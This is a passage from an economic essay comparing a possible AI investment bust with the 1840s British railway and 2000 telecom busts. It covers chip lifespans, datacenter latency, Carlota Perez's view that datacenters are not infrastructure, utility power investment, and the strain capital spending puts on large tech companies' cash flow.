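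The stock of chips is also unusually young because it has grown so fast. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, every chip lasted exactly four years, and everyone then stopped buying, just over 60% of the computing power would still be working after three years and none after four. Nobody expects purchases to stop completely, but the same pause would have done less damage to a British railway company, which would still have had its railway after four years without building.

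Greenstein also thinks remote datacenters would serve customers poorly because signals take time to travel, but this objection is weaker. A reader of the article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. An extra twentieth of a second would matter for live translation or conversation, but most people would not notice it. A datacenter built to train models could therefore serve many users after a crash, if people still wanted what it produced.

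The economist Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, goes further and says that AI datacenters aren't infrastructure. In her view, infrastructure gives businesses access to many more customers, as canals, railways and the telegraph did. Bubbles can be useful because they pay for a whole network before any part of it can make a profit. She compares AI datacenters to "very expensive steel plants" because they are production capacity, and the internet already connects them to customers.

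Perez's distinction matters less for the date of transformative AI than for the wider economy, because a lab can train models in a datacenter whether or not economists call it infrastructure. But the distinction weakens the hope that a bust would help newcomers. After the dot-com crash, a start-up could use old fiber just as easily as a large company could. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton quoted in the Bulletin, argues that a start-up with cheap three-year-old chips would still be competing with companies that can afford the latest ones.

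The longest-lasting part of the AI boom may be its electricity supply. American utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to meet demand from datacenters. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told the Bulletin that much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary if many datacenters closed. Power plants might still sell to other customers, and long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances. If AI investment returned five years later, developers would have to buy new chips but could connect them to power much faster than they can today. This would speed up the recovery more than it would shorten the delay before it, because labs would lack chips until investment returned.

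### Finished networks and moving frontiers

A railway needs a lot of money to build and much less after that. When British investors stopped paying for new lines in the late 1840s, trains kept running on the old ones, and the economy kept benefiting. Similarly, people could keep using existing AI models after a crash and find new uses for them, and the cost of running them would keep falling as long as chips and methods improved.

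Making AI more capable is different, because each further step has so far needed more computing power than the last. If telecom companies had needed five times as much fiber every year to make the internet better, the cuts after 2000 would have done much more damage. The railway and telecom busts are therefore better evidence about how AI would spread than about how fast the best models would improve. They are reassuring if today's systems, widely used, could nearly transform the economy, but less so if transformative AI depends on several more years of frontier research.

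The finances also differ, in AI's favor. Most railway and telecom companies had no other large business to support them when investors left, while Alphabet and Microsoft have several. Greenstein recalls that before the AI boom, some big technology companies had so much unspent cash that economists complained. This advantage has shrunk quickly. In June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were putting 60% of their operating cash flow into capital expenditure, which the Bulletin calls a record. By autumn 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations still generated enough cash to cover its spending.

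Alphabet may have more in common with DuPont in 1930 than with a Victorian railway company, since DuPont also had older products to pay for its research. But DuPont spent little on developing neoprene relative to its sales, and it had seven years between the discovery and the commercial launch. AI is a much heavier burden on Alphabet's finances, and Alphabet's rivals are only months behind.
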